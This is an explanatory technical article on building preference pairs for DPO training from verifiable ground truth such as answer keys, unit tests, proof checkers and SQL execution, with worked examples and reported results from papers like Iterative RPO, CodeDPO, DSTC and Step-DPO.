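# Building preference pairs from verified answers, checked facts and other ground truth

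## What is a preference pair, and where can its label come from?

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a large language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example is a prompt with two responses, one marked as better, and training shifts the model towards the better one. Developers usually apply it after the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus and has then trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives a common reason for the extra stage: people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

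In the early work, the comparisons mostly recorded which responses people liked. Many prompts allow a more objective comparison. An arithmetic problem has a correct answer, and a program either passes its tests or fails them. A developer can use the answer or the tests to decide which response counts as better, so no rater has to read either response.

### The policy, the pair and the reference model

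A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Researchers call the model a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and write π(y | x) for the probability that it gives response y to prompt x. This probability is tiny for a response of ordinary length, so the calculations use logarithms.

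A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked better (chosen) and one marked worse (rejected). Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions can change and that it is worth checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer, perhaps because of the name, the caution or the fuller reply, but the label does not record which. A procedure that looked up the name would have produced the same label, and the reason for the label would be known.

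Training also needs a reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training, to measure change against. The log-ratio of a response is the natural log of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. A log-ratio of 0 means the response is as probable as it was before preference training. At +2 it is about 7.4 times as probable, and at −3 its probability has fallen to about a twentieth of what it was. The margin of a pair is the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected response's log-ratio.

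### From Bradley-Terry to the DPO loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method of that name (DPO), which is derived from an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF has two stages. The developer first trains a reward model to predict which responses raters will prefer, then uses reinforcement learning to move the policy towards responses with high predicted reward. DPO has the same objective but uses a single loss and no separate reward model.

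Both methods rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It gives every response a score r and makes the chance that one response beats another depend only on the gap between their scores:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability, and the four-step derivation of DPO depends on this.

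1. RLHF looks for the policy that earns the highest average reward after a penalty for moving away from the reference model: maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ πref). The KL divergence is the average log-ratio over responses that the policy itself produces, and β (beta) sets the price of moving.

2. This problem has an exact solution: π⋆(y | x) = πref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x). Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they sum to one. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on post-training, shows why no other policy does better. With some algebra the objective turns into the KL divergence between π and the right-hand side, plus a term that π cannot affect, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide.

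3. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy: r(x, y) = β · log( π⋆(y | x) / πref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x). The reward is β times the log-ratio, plus a constant that depends on the prompt alone.

4. Bradley-Terry subtracts one reward from the other, and since both responses answer the same prompt, the constant cancels. This is fortunate, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response and nobody can compute it. What remains is P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(β · margin). The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the dataset:

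loss = −log σ(β · margin)

Suppose β is 0.1 and the log-ratios are +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one. The margin is 5 and the scaled margin is 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is about 0.62, the loss is about 0.47. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every log-ratio is 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. Training has lowered the loss by widening the margin. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 would give the same loss of 0.47, but the chosen response would then be less probable than it was before training, an effect researchers call likelihood displacement.

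β determines how far the policy must move from the reference model to reach a given loss. At β = 0.5, a margin of 1 would have been enough to produce the loss of 0.47, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues show that the loss also scales each pair's update by σ(−β · margin), which is 0.5 at the start and 0.38 in the example, so pairs that the policy already orders correctly count for less. When they removed this factor, the model could degenerate.

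The DPO loss takes a few lines of code, and training on it doesn't require the model to generate new text. Open models released in 2025, such as Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, used DPO. Lambert still considers it a way to get a solid model, but not the best one, and notes that most laboratories have the engineering resources for methods that can achieve better results.

Labels from an answer key fit the Bradley-Terry formula a little awkwardly. If raters choose one response over another 80% of the time, the loss is lowest at a scaled margin of about 1.4, which is an unscaled margin of about 14 at β = 0.1. A procedure that never errs picks the correct response every time, and no finite margin gives a probability of one. The loss therefore keeps falling as the margin widens, and where the policy ends up depends more on the length of training than on β. Some alternative losses set a target margin for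 this reason.

### Raters, AI judges and checkers

The source of a label affects what the policy learns, even though the loss does not depend on it. Possible sources differ a good deal in price and in the mistakes they make.

A human rater follows a set of instructions and reports which of two responses they prefer. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes that a small contract with a specialist vendor for such labels costs about $500,000, that deliveries typically run for six weeks, and that the buyer should expect to discard some of the early batches. Lambert puts the 2026 price of each comparison at one dollar or more, sometimes above ten. Raters also disagree with one another. When Rafailov and colleagues had several people judge the same pairs of summaries, the raters agreed 87% of the time where one system was plainly weaker and 65% of the time where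 the two were close.

Disagreement of this sort tends to average out over a large dataset, but a bias that raters share does not. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that overall preference scores under-represent factual errors and inconsistency, and that raters prefer answers written in a more assertive tone. People's preferences are therefore a weak way to teach a model to be accurate. Even when the rater is right, the chosen response is only the better of the two, as Lambert points out, and both may be wrong.

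An AI judge is a language model that reads the two responses and picks one, in place of a human rater, at far lower cost. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that an AI label cost 6 cents and a human label 67 cents. The human estimate is based on a rate of 11 cents per 50 words and an average of 304 words to read. By 2026, according to Lambert, an AI label cost less than one cent. AI judges are also consistent. On 300 samples in *TaP* (2025), they agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, compared with almost 80% for human annotators.

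However, consistency can come from a shared bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five AI judges on 30 pairs with the same content, one version in plain prose and the other with markdown formatting. Four of the five chose the formatted version almost every time, while the human annotators agreed with each other 53% of the time, barely above chance. The sample is small, but the gap is wide. AI judges also tend to favour their own responses over those of other models.

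Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. The part about AI labels holds up well, but the part about human labels seems to understate their bias, given people's taste for assertiveness. *DSArena* (2026) compared AI agents on data-science tasks and found that people and AI judges disagreed on roughly a third of the comparisons. People also favoured length more, picking the report with more pages 68.9% of the time, against 57.6% for the AI judges.

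A checker is any procedure that labels a response without a human rater, such as a script that compares the final number with an answer key (papers often call it a verifier). It measures one property. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, its output is typically a 0 or a 1, which is less noisy than human feedback but gives no information about tone, helpfulness or safety. A checker that looked up the name of the South African president would rank GPT-4's answer above "Jacob Zuma", but would give the same score to GPT-4's answer and the bare words "Cyril Ramaphosa".

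Checking one more response usually takes only computing time, but somebody has to write the answer key or the tests first. A checker can produce a false positive, when it accepts a wrong response, or a false negative, when it rejects a right one. Unlike a tired rater, a checking script makes the same mistake every time the same flaw comes up, so its errors do not average out.

### Four kinds of ground truth

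*Lecture 8* of Lambert's course describes preferences as "what we reach for when there is no right answer". Training on verified pairs applies preference-training methods where there is a right answer, or something close to one, which can take four forms.

The simplest source of a label is a checkable answer. In mathematics, the chosen response reaches the correct result and the rejected response does not. For code, *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) lists compilers and unit tests as the checkers, and describes a variant of DPO that treats correct outputs as preferred. Some instructions are checkable too, such as Lambert's example of a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must start with the letter g. The developer prompts a model once with this constraint and once without it, then stores both poems with the constrained prompt. The poems must share a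 prompt for the constant in step 4 to cancel.

For longer texts, the label can come from reference facts. A biography has no single correct answer, but a pipeline can extract its atomic claims (single factual statements) and check each against an encyclopedia or search results. The response with the larger share of supported claims can then become the chosen response.

Sometimes the ground truth is a piece of writing. For example, a developer can use a fact-checking organisation's published explanation of why a rumour is false as the chosen response, and a model's own attempt as the rejected one. No procedure checks the chosen text, so its label depends on trust in whoever wrote it.

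The last form is a ground-truth model, which is a model, solver or simulator whose output the developer treats as fact when judging responses. In the first experiment with DPO, Rafailov and colleagues had a small language model, GPT-2-large, continue film reviews, and a sentiment classifier marked the more positive of two continuations as chosen. Because the classifier defined what counted as good, they could measure each trained policy's reward exactly, which is impossible with a dataset of human opinions. In a sweep of 22 runs across several methods, DPO achieved higher reward for a given distance from the reference model than PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, even when PPO received the classifier's scores directly. However, a classifier can be wrong about whether a review is positive, and the experiment could not detect such errors.

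### One response at a time

A human rater normally sees two responses side by side and says which is better. A checker evaluates one response at a time, and the developer then combines two results into a pair. When one of the responses is a trusted text, the developer often assumes, without checking, that the model's own attempt is worse.

Suppose the policy samples eight responses to a maths problem and the checker accepts three. The pass rate, the share of sampled responses that the checker accepts, is 3/8. Any accepted response can be paired with any rejected one, so eight checks yield 15 possible pairs. A rater comparing every response with every other would have to make 28 comparisons. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the prompt yields no pairs. The checker also doesn't rank the three accepted responses against each other, even if one reads much better than the others. Some reinforcement-learning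 methods, such as GRPO, use the eight verdicts directly without forming pairs.

The checker doesn't determine which of the 15 pairs to use, and much of the later trouble starts with that choice. A developer may pair a short correct solution with a long wrong one. The label is right, but the two texts also differ in length, and the loss acts on the whole of both. If one of the three accepted responses is actually wrong, the error spoils all five pairs that include it.

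How the developer combines the judgements also affects whether the Bradley-Terry model suits the data. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that it does when, for a given prompt, the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently from two separate distributions. Drawing at random from a pool of accepted responses and a pool of rejected ones meets this condition. A response's score is then the log of the ratio of its probability under the first distribution to its probability under the second. In the limiting case of a perfect checker, no response belongs to both pools, so the scores become infinite, as the loss already suggested.

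Producing the chosen response by editing the rejected one breaks the independence, and Pukdee and colleagues identify this practice as a sign that the Bradley-Terry model may not fit. They also measured the effect of a poor fit on artificial data. After 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted preference probabilities was 0.066 for data that violated Bradley-Terry, against 0.028 for data that obeyed it. The experiment measured error in predicting preferences, so it does not show that edited pairs train a worse policy. Edited pairs also have an advantage, because the two responses can be nearly identical apart from the mistake.

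## How are pairs built from answers that a program can check?

When a program can check the answer, the developer samples several responses to each prompt, runs the checker on each one, and pairs correct responses with incorrect ones. The developer then trains the model on these pairs and repeats the process on the same prompts with the new model. Several of the methods for code address problems for which nobody has written tests.

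### A full example from grade-school maths

In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) applied this cycle to Llama-2-70B-Chat, a model from 2023. Current models are far stronger, but the experiment is still useful because it compared the full procedure with several simpler ones on the same data.

The prompts came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, about 7,500 of them for training. In one, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the question is how many she sold altogether. Each problem comes with a written solution and a final numerical answer.

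1. The current model wrote N = 30 solutions to every problem. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and then the words "Final answer", so that a script could find the number.

2. The script compared the number with the answer key. An exact match scored 1 and anything else scored 0. The script did not look at the reasoning.

3. Solutions that scored 1 went into a correct pool and the rest into an incorrect pool.

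4. The script moved down both pools at once, taking one solution from each, until it had K = 10 pairs for the problem. If it reached the end of a pool, it started again from the top.

5. The model trained on the pairs with the DPO loss plus an NLL term, which directly raises the probability of the chosen response. The model from the start of the round served as the reference model.

6. The new model returned to step 1, with the same problems and fresh solutions. Pairs from earlier rounds were not used again.

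The limit of ten pairs per problem keeps a few problems from dominating the data. A problem with 2 correct and 28 incorrect solutions has 56 possible pairs, and one with 15 of each has 225. With the limit, each contributes ten. The first problem's ten pairs contain ten different incorrect solutions, and each correct solution appears five times.

Pang and colleagues removed examples that were too long and problems that the model always solved, which left 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round. They then measured accuracy on the test problems using one answer per problem.

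| Training | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| DPO alone on the first round's pairs | 61.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the dataset's written solutions | 63.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions (STaR, one round) | 65.2% |
| DPO with the NLL term, round 1 | 73.1% |
| Round 2 | 78.0% |
| Round 3 | 81.1% |
| Round 4 | 81.6% |

STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) is an older method that also samples solutions and checks them, but it trains only on the correct ones. The difference between 65.2% and 73.1% is a fair estimate of what the incorrect solutions added. Pang and colleagues explain it by pointing out that when they trained on correct solutions alone, the probability of the incorrect ones rose almost as much, presumably because the two share so much wording. A loss that includes a rejected response can widen the gap between the two probabilities.

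However, training on the pairs using DPO without the NLL term reached only 61.8%, lower than either form of supervised fine-tuning, apparently because it made the correct solutions less probable as well as the incorrect ones.

Repeating the process also helped, by more than the extra data alone would explain. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave 74.8%, while a second round with fresh solutions gave 78.0%. Later rounds helped less, and the fourth added half a point. Pang and colleagues suggest that a model can learn only so much from a fixed set of problems.

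Some of the improvement came from making the model more reliable on problems that it could already solve some of the time. Before training, taking the model's most common answer from 32 attempts at each problem gave an accuracy of 70.7%. Voting alone therefore gained 15 points, compared with 26 from training. Training also raised the accuracy with voting, to 88.7%.

The pattern was similar on two other datasets. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 86.7% on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and from 12.5% to 20.8% on MATH, a set of competition math problems. With DPO alone, accuracy on MATH was 12.4%.

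### Which prompts yield a pair?

A prompt is usable only if its samples include both a correct and an incorrect response. With a pass rate of p, the chance that all N samples are correct is p^N, and the chance that all are incorrect is (1 − p)^N. This assumes independent samples. The chance of a mixed group is what remains:

P(mixed) = 1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N

| Pass rate | N = 8 | N = 30 |
|---|---|---|
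| 1% | 8% | 26% |
| 5% | 34% | 79% |
| 20% | 83% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 95% | 34% | 79% |

Extra samples help most on problems that the model almost always or almost never solves. If the model solves a problem half the time, 8 samples are plenty. At a pass rate of 5%, the chance of getting a pair more than doubles when the number of samples rises from 8 to 30.

The formula is symmetric, so a problem that the model nearly always solves is as unlikely to yield a pair as one that it nearly always fails. Pairs therefore become scarcer as training improves the model. On ARC, Pang and colleagues had about 20,000 pairs in the first round, 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third, because the model no longer gave wrong answers to many of the questions. They had expected something like this, so in the later rounds they raised the sampling temperature, which makes the model's choice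 of words more random, in the hope of getting enough wrong answers.

A hard problem may have no correct samples. On GSM8K, Pang and colleagues added the dataset's written solution (the gold solution) to every problem's pool of correct answers, so the pool was never empty. A pair then needs only one incorrect sample. If each of N samples is correct with probability p, the chance of getting at least one incorrect sample is 1 − p^N, which is practically 100% for a hard problem.

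A person wrote the gold solution, so a pair that sets it against the model's own attempt differs in style as well as correctness, and the loss can widen the margin by learning either difference. The remedy also requires a dataset with full solutions. ARC supplies only the letter of the right option, so its questions without a correct sample were left out.

On multiple-choice questions, a model can be right by guessing. If it guesses among four options, its pass rate is 25%, so 30 samples will almost certainly include both right and wrong answers even though the model knows nothing. The chosen response may then contain poor reasoning that ended in a lucky guess. Pang and colleagues acknowledge this noise, but accuracy on ARC still rose.

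### When the model also writes the tests

Pairs for code can be built the same way as for maths if people have written good tests, but such tests are scarce. According to *CodeDPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method called Code-Optimise had only 384 problems to build its pairs from. A language model can write tests for any number of problems, but some of the tests will be wrong and will fail correct programs, so the developer can't be sure which programs or which tests are right.

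Zhang and colleagues score programs and tests together, assuming that a test is more credible if many programs pass it and that a program is more likely to be correct if it passes credible tests. Because the scores depend on each other, they are calculated over repeated rounds, much as Google's PageRank algorithm ranks web pages by the rank of the pages that link to them. Every program and test starts with a score of 1. In each round, a program's new score is 1 − d times its old score plus d times the sum of the scores of the tests it passes. A test's score is updated in the same way, using the scores of the programs that pass it.

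Their small example has three programs and three tests, with d = 0.5. Program 1 passes Tests 1 and 2, Program 2 passes only Test 1, and Program 3 passes only Test 3.

The method updates the test scores first. Two programs pass test 1, so its score becomes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 1) = 1.5. Tests 2 and 3 are each passed by one program, so their scores stay at 1. Program 1's score then becomes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1.5 + 1) = 1.75.

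In the second round, Test 1 rises to 2.25 and Test 2 to 1.375, which gives Program 1 a score of 0.5 × 1.75 + 0.5 × (2.25 + 1.375) = 2.69.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 (passes Tests 1 and 2) | 1 | 1.75 | 2.69 |
| Program 2 (passes Test 1) | 1 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Program 3 (passes Test 3) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(The formula printed in *CodeDPO* uses the previous round's test scores, which would give Program 1 a score of 1.5 after one round. The sample code updates the tests first, and its results match the published example.)

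Programs 2 and 3 show why the method can do better than simply counting the tests each program passes. Each passes one test, so a count would rank them equal. The method ranks Program 2 higher because another program also passes its test, while only Program 3 passes Test 3. A test that every program passes, such as one that asserts that true is true, adds the same amount to every program's score.

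For the actual dataset, Zhang and colleagues sampled 15 programs and tests for each problem, set d to 0.85 and ran ten rounds. They discarded pairs with nearly equal scores, which left 93,000 pairs for correctness. Another 21,000 pairs matched faster programs with slower ones. They measured running time on the tests that the top-ranked program passed. The whole dataset cost about $80.

To check whether the scores tracked correctness, they applied the method to HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems with trusted tests. The rank correlation between score and actual accuracy was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for a count of passed tests and 0.61 for a rule that treated every generated test as correct.

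The better ranking also produced a better model. DeepSeekCoder-1.3B, a small code model, solved 31.5% of HumanEval problems before training on these pairs. Training on pairs from the mutual scores raised this to 42.1%, compared with 37.2% for pairs from the count and 34.8% for pairs from the strict rule. Training on pairs with random labels lowered it to 21.3%.

Part of the gain, though, probably came from the small model imitating programs written by another model, DeepSeekCoder-V2. Supervised fine-tuning on the top-ranked programs alone reached 39.0%. Agreement among programs is also weaker evidence of correctness when one model wrote them all. If the model makes the same mistake on a problem each time, the wrong programs will pass the wrong tests.

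### Making the label true even if the test is wrong

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DSTC*, started from the same doubtful material, but the model being trained wrote all of it. For each problem, the model produces several programs and an equal number of tests, and a script runs every program against every test. Four rules then select one pair:

- The chosen program is the one that passes the most tests.
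- The chosen test is the hardest test that this program passes, meaning the one that the fewest programs pass.
- The rejected test is the easiest test that at least one program fails.
- The rejected program is the one that passes the fewest tests among those that fail the rejected test.

In the three-program example, the chosen program is Program 1 and the chosen test is Test 2, which only Program 1 passes. The rejected test is Test 1. Only Program 3 fails it, so Program 3 is the rejected program.

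The method then joins the selected program and test into one response, separated by a statement that the code should satisfy the assertions that follow. The chosen response is Program 1 with Test 2, and the rejected response is Program 3 with Test 1. The label now reflects whether the program passes the test it is paired with. Execution has confirmed that Program 1 passes Test 2 and that Program 3 fails Test 1, although Program 1 may be incorrect and the tests may be poor.

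The drawback is that the model learns partly to write code and tests that agree with each other, and such code can still be wrong. Preferring hard tests is also risky, because a test that almost every program fails may itself be wrong. The scoring in *CodeDPO* would give such a test little weight.

Liu and colleagues checked the selected programs with tests from a much larger model. The chosen program was correct in 51.9% of pairs and the rejected program in 16.7%. In 36.9% of pairs, the chosen program was correct and the rejected one was not, compared with 26.2% of pairs built without the rules.

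These figures also imply that both programs were correct in about 15% of pairs and both were wrong in about 46%. The rules preferred a wrong program to a correct one in less than 2% of pairs.

DPO on these pairs modestly raised StarCoder2-15B-Instruct's HumanEval score from 72.0% to 74.4%, a difference of four problems. DPO on pairs built without the method lowered the score from 72.0% to 70.1%.

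The difference was larger with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), a loss that learns from single responses labelled good or bad. Without the method, KTO lowered the model's score to 62.8%, and with it the score rose to 73.8%. The main benefit here may be protection from bad labels.

The evidence for joining programs to tests is weaker than the evidence for the selection rules. Without this step, the HumanEval score fell back to 72.0%, but the score on MBPP, another set of basic Python problems, rose slightly from 76.4% to 76.7%.

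### Testing one function at a time

A long program can fail because of one bad line. Training on a pair of whole programs then penalises everything in the rejected one, including the parts that work. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (Nechnech, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by testing each function separately.

One method starts with programming problems that have a reference solution and a trusted test suite. A larger code model rewrites the solution as several functions, and the rewrite must still pass the original tests. The same model then writes tests for each function. A test is kept only if the reference function passes it and the test's result depends on the function's output. About 83% of the testable functions have at least one usable test.

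The model being trained then receives a skeleton of the program, with the functions named and described but empty, and fills it in eight times. Each function it writes replaces the original in the reference program and runs against its own tests. Because everything else in the program is correct, a failure points to that function. Each completed program also runs against the full test suite, which gives a label for the whole program.

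This method depends on whether the generated tests can detect mistakes. Nechnech and colleagues examined this with mutation testing, which means deliberately introducing errors into a correct function and checking whether its tests fail. They reversed comparisons, swapped arithmetic operators and altered constants, among other changes. The tests rejected 25,880 of 27,958 altered functions, a kill rate of 92.6%.

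This is a good result, but models do not make mistakes by flipping operators at random. In one problem about matching pairs of shoes, a wrong function passed its only test, which used an empty list.

In a second experiment, Nechnech and colleagues took the model's own failing programs that contained both passing and failing functions, and replaced the failing functions with the reference versions. This repaired 74.9% of the programs, compared with 32.9% when they replaced the same number of functions at random and 1.2% when they replaced functions that had passed. The labels therefore usually identify the part that caused the failure.

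They train with KTO rather than DPO, with one term for the whole program and one for each function. KTO also doesn't need a group that contains both passing and failing attempts. If all eight attempts fail, the model can still learn from a failed one with KTO, whereas DPO needs a passing attempt to pair it with.

The improvement was mainly on hard problems. On the hard subset of BigCodeBench, which tests the use of many software libraries, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct solved 10.1% before training. DPO and ordinary KTO both reached 11.5% (17 of 148 problems), and the function-level method reached 12.8% (19 problems). A difference of two problems would mean little by itself, but the function-level method beat ordinary KTO in all three repeated training runs, and also on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems (12.7% against 11.6%). On HumanEval and MBPP there was almost no difference.

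The most useful labels were those that contradicted the test suite. Some programs passed the full suite even though one of their functions failed its own tests. In a task-scheduling problem, for example, a function left out one term of a maximum and gave too small an answer for some inputs, none of which the suite covered. When Nechnech and colleagues removed these conflicting labels, the score on the hard subset fell back to 11.5%.

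They also tried replacing execution with an AI judge, GPT-5.4 mini, which predicted from each function and its tests whether the function would pass. It agreed with execution on 94.1% of the failing functions but only 52.2% of the passing ones. Training on its labels cut the score on the hard subset by about a quarter, to below that of the untrained model. Running the tests takes relatively little compute. Building the data for this model took about 78 GPU-hours, more than half of which went to writing tests that can be reused for other models.

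### Proof checkers

Proof assistants such as Lean are the strictest checkers available. A person or a model writes a proof in a formal language, and Lean accepts it only if every step follows. Each step, called a tactic, changes what remains to be proved.

*GDEPO* (2026) argues that DPO suits this setting badly because ranking whole responses makes no use of Lean's detailed feedback. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *OptProver*, instead build pairs from single steps in proofs of theorems in mathematical optimisation. Their 7-billion-parameter model searches for a proof by trying several tactics at each point and exploring the resulting branches. When the search finds a complete proof, every tactic in it becomes a chosen response. The rejected responses are tactics the model tried at the same points that either caused an error or led to no proof before the search budget ran out.

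Some tactics are valid but unhelpful. Suppose the goal is to show that a sum of terms u·log(u/v) − u + v is at least zero, where all the u and v are positive. A prover might split off the sum of the v terms, which is obviously positive, and try to show that the rest is at least zero. Lean accepts this step, but the rest may be negative, so the proof can no longer be completed.

The chosen label is more certain than the rejected one. Lean guarantees that the chosen tactic belongs to a real proof, but a rejected tactic might also have led to a proof if the search had run longer. Li and colleagues accept this deliberately because they want the model to prefer quick routes to a proof.

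The model initially solved 32.0% of 400 test problems, with a search budget of 32 attempts. Repeated supervised training on its own proofs raised this to 50.0%, and standard DPO then raised it to 52.0%. A tailored version of DPO reached 55.25% by penalising the valid but unhelpful tactics and giving less weight to tokens that had low probability under the reference model. The preference pairs helped, but most of the improvement came from supervised training.

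### Database queries

A program can also check a model's translation of a question into SQL, the language of database queries. The checker runs the model's query and a reference query on the same database and compares the results, so a query can pass even if it is written very differently from the reference. However, *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that a correct query can fail because of a timeout, and a wrong one can pass if the database's contents are very simple.

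Zhai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ExCoT*, trained Llama-3.1-70B in this way. They first had GPT-4o write up to 32 solutions per question, each with reasoning followed by a query, and used the correct ones for supervised fine-tuning. They then ran one round of DPO on pairs of GPT-4o's correct and incorrect solutions, and two more on pairs of the model's own solutions. On BIRD, a benchmark of questions about realistic databases, the share of correct queries was 57.4% for the original model, 58.1% after supervised fine-tuning, 66.3% after the first round of DPO and 68.5% after the third.

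The responses had to include reasoning for DPO to help. When they contained only the query, the fine-tuned model scored 62.0% and the model trained with DPO scored 60.0%. Zhai and colleagues suggest that a bare query provides too little information for the loss, whereas written reasoning shows where the logic went wrong.

A prompt can become usable during training. GPT-4o failed all 32 attempts at one question, which asked for a figure about the school with the highest average reading score, so the question yielded no pair. After the first round of DPO, the new model got it right once in 32 attempts, which was enough to form a pair, and after the next round it succeeded five times. Overall, though, the number of usable pairs fell, as it had on ARC, from over 2,000 to about 560 by a third round on the model's own solutions, and that round brought little further benefit.

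*KwaiSQL* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that uses pairs differently. The team first trained Qwen3.8-27B with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards each response relative to the others for the same prompt. They sampled 16 responses per question and kept only the questions whose responses earned different rewards, since GRPO also provides no training signal when every response earns the same reward.

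Once progress stalled, they switched to DPO. Each prompt contained the question, two candidate queries labelled A and B, and a summary of what each query returned. The chosen response was the letter of the better query, and the rejected response was the other letter.

Learning to choose also made the model slightly better at writing queries. Zhao and colleagues measured the share of questions for which at least one of 16 sampled queries was correct. This share rose from 80.8% to 81.8% with GRPO, then to 82.8% after the training on letters. The second gain is about 16 questions on this benchmark, and they report only one training run, so the result needs to be replicated. They attribute the gain to the model using the same parameters to write and judge queries, which means an update that improves its judgement can also improve its writing.

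## How can a pair single out the step that went wrong?

A checker that compares final answers gives one label to a whole solution, even though most of the steps in a wrong solution may be right. For code, Nechnech and colleagues avoided this problem by testing each function separately. Reasoning in plain language has no tests for its individual steps, so developers have to find the mistake another way or insert one themselves.

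### What DPO does to the correct steps

Suppose Ana buys 4 pens at $3 each and 2 notebooks at $5 each, and pays with $30. How much change does she get? A model answers in four steps:

1. The pens cost 4 × 3 = 12.
2. The notebooks cost 2 × 5 = 10.
3. Together they cost 12 + 10 = 24.
4. The change is 30 − 24 = 6.

The right answer is 8, so the checker rejects the solution. The only mistake is in step 3. Step 4 subtracts correctly from the wrong total.

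The log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its steps, each calculated given the text before it. DPO pushes this sum down for a rejected response, which can make the correct steps less probable along with the wrong one. Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, object that a solution with one arithmetic slip gets the same label as a fundamentally flawed one. They have an AI judge grade solutions on a continuous scale, which separates the two cases but doesn't locate the slip.

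Conversely, training can reinforce a bad token in a chosen response. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, gives an example of a solution that reached the correct answer despite containing an improbable token that made failure more likely. DPO on the whole text would have strongly reinforced that token.

Both problems shrink if the two responses share an opening. If the chosen response repeats steps 1 and 2 of the rejected response word for word, the log-ratios for those steps appear in both sums and cancel in the margin, so the loss depends only on what comes after the split. The location of the split still has to be chosen.

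### Asking GPT-4 to find the mistake

In *Step-DPO*, Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) treat a single step as the response. The prompt consists of the problem and the correct steps before the first mistake. The chosen response is a correct next step, and the rejected response is the mistaken step. For Ana's problem, the chosen response would be "12 + 10 = 22" and the rejected response would be "12 + 10 = 24". The pair would not include step 4. They use the ordinary DPO loss.

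GPT-4 or a person has to find the first wrong step. The answer key shows that the original solution failed, but it can't confirm that the step they picked is the first wrong one.

Lai and colleagues raised accuracy on MATH by nearly 3 points for models with over 70 billion parameters, using 10,000 such pairs and fewer than 500 training steps. They found that reasoning steps written by the model itself worked better than those written by people or GPT-4, which the model would be unlikely to produce.

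### Resampling from each step

A developer can also locate the mistake using only an answer key. The model continues the solution many times from each step, and the checker counts how many continuations reach the right answer. Suppose 17 of 20 continuations from the end of step 2 reach the right answer, 8, but only 1 of 20 does from the end of step 3. The mistake is then probably in step 3. The pass rates are estimates, even though the checker verifies every final answer.

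*MDPO* (Lin, 2025) applies this to wrong solutions and flags any step after which the error rate rises. The model then continues from just before the flagged step until it finds a path to the correct answer, and that path becomes the chosen response.

Counting any rise in the error rate as a sign of a faulty step seems too lenient. If a harmless step leaves the true pass rate at 50%, and the model makes eight attempts from before the step and eight from after it, the measured error rate will rise by chance about 40% of the time.

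*MDPO* adds two other kinds of pair, one of which is the usual pair of whole solutions. For the other, GPT-4 finds and corrects the first calculation error in a solution, the solution continues from the corrected step, and the checker confirms the final answer.

The Phi-4 team took resampling down to single tokens, in a method they call pivotal token search:

1. Take a full solution and estimate the pass rate at its start and end.
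2. If the two differ by more than a set threshold, split the solution into segments and estimate the pass rate at the boundary.
3. Keep splitting any segment across which the pass rate changes sharply, until the segment is a single token.
4. Use everything before that token as the prompt. The chosen response is one token that raises the pass rate, and the rejected response is one that lowers it.

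The search takes much less compute than testing every token, but it can miss some pivotal tokens. If the pass rate rises and then falls back within a segment, its two ends have similar pass rates and the search stops. The team used only questions with a pass rate between 20% and 80%, since pivotal tokens are rare in very easy or very hard ones. They built about 250,000 pairs, mostly from multiple-choice and math questions.

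Many of the tokens were not mistakes. In one algebra problem, the model could validly cross-multiply or multiply both sides by the denominators, but the choice could move its chance of success from 42% to 93%, and this model was more likely to succeed by cross-multiplying. Resampling therefore finds the steps that hurt a particular model, even though a teacher might not mark them wrong.

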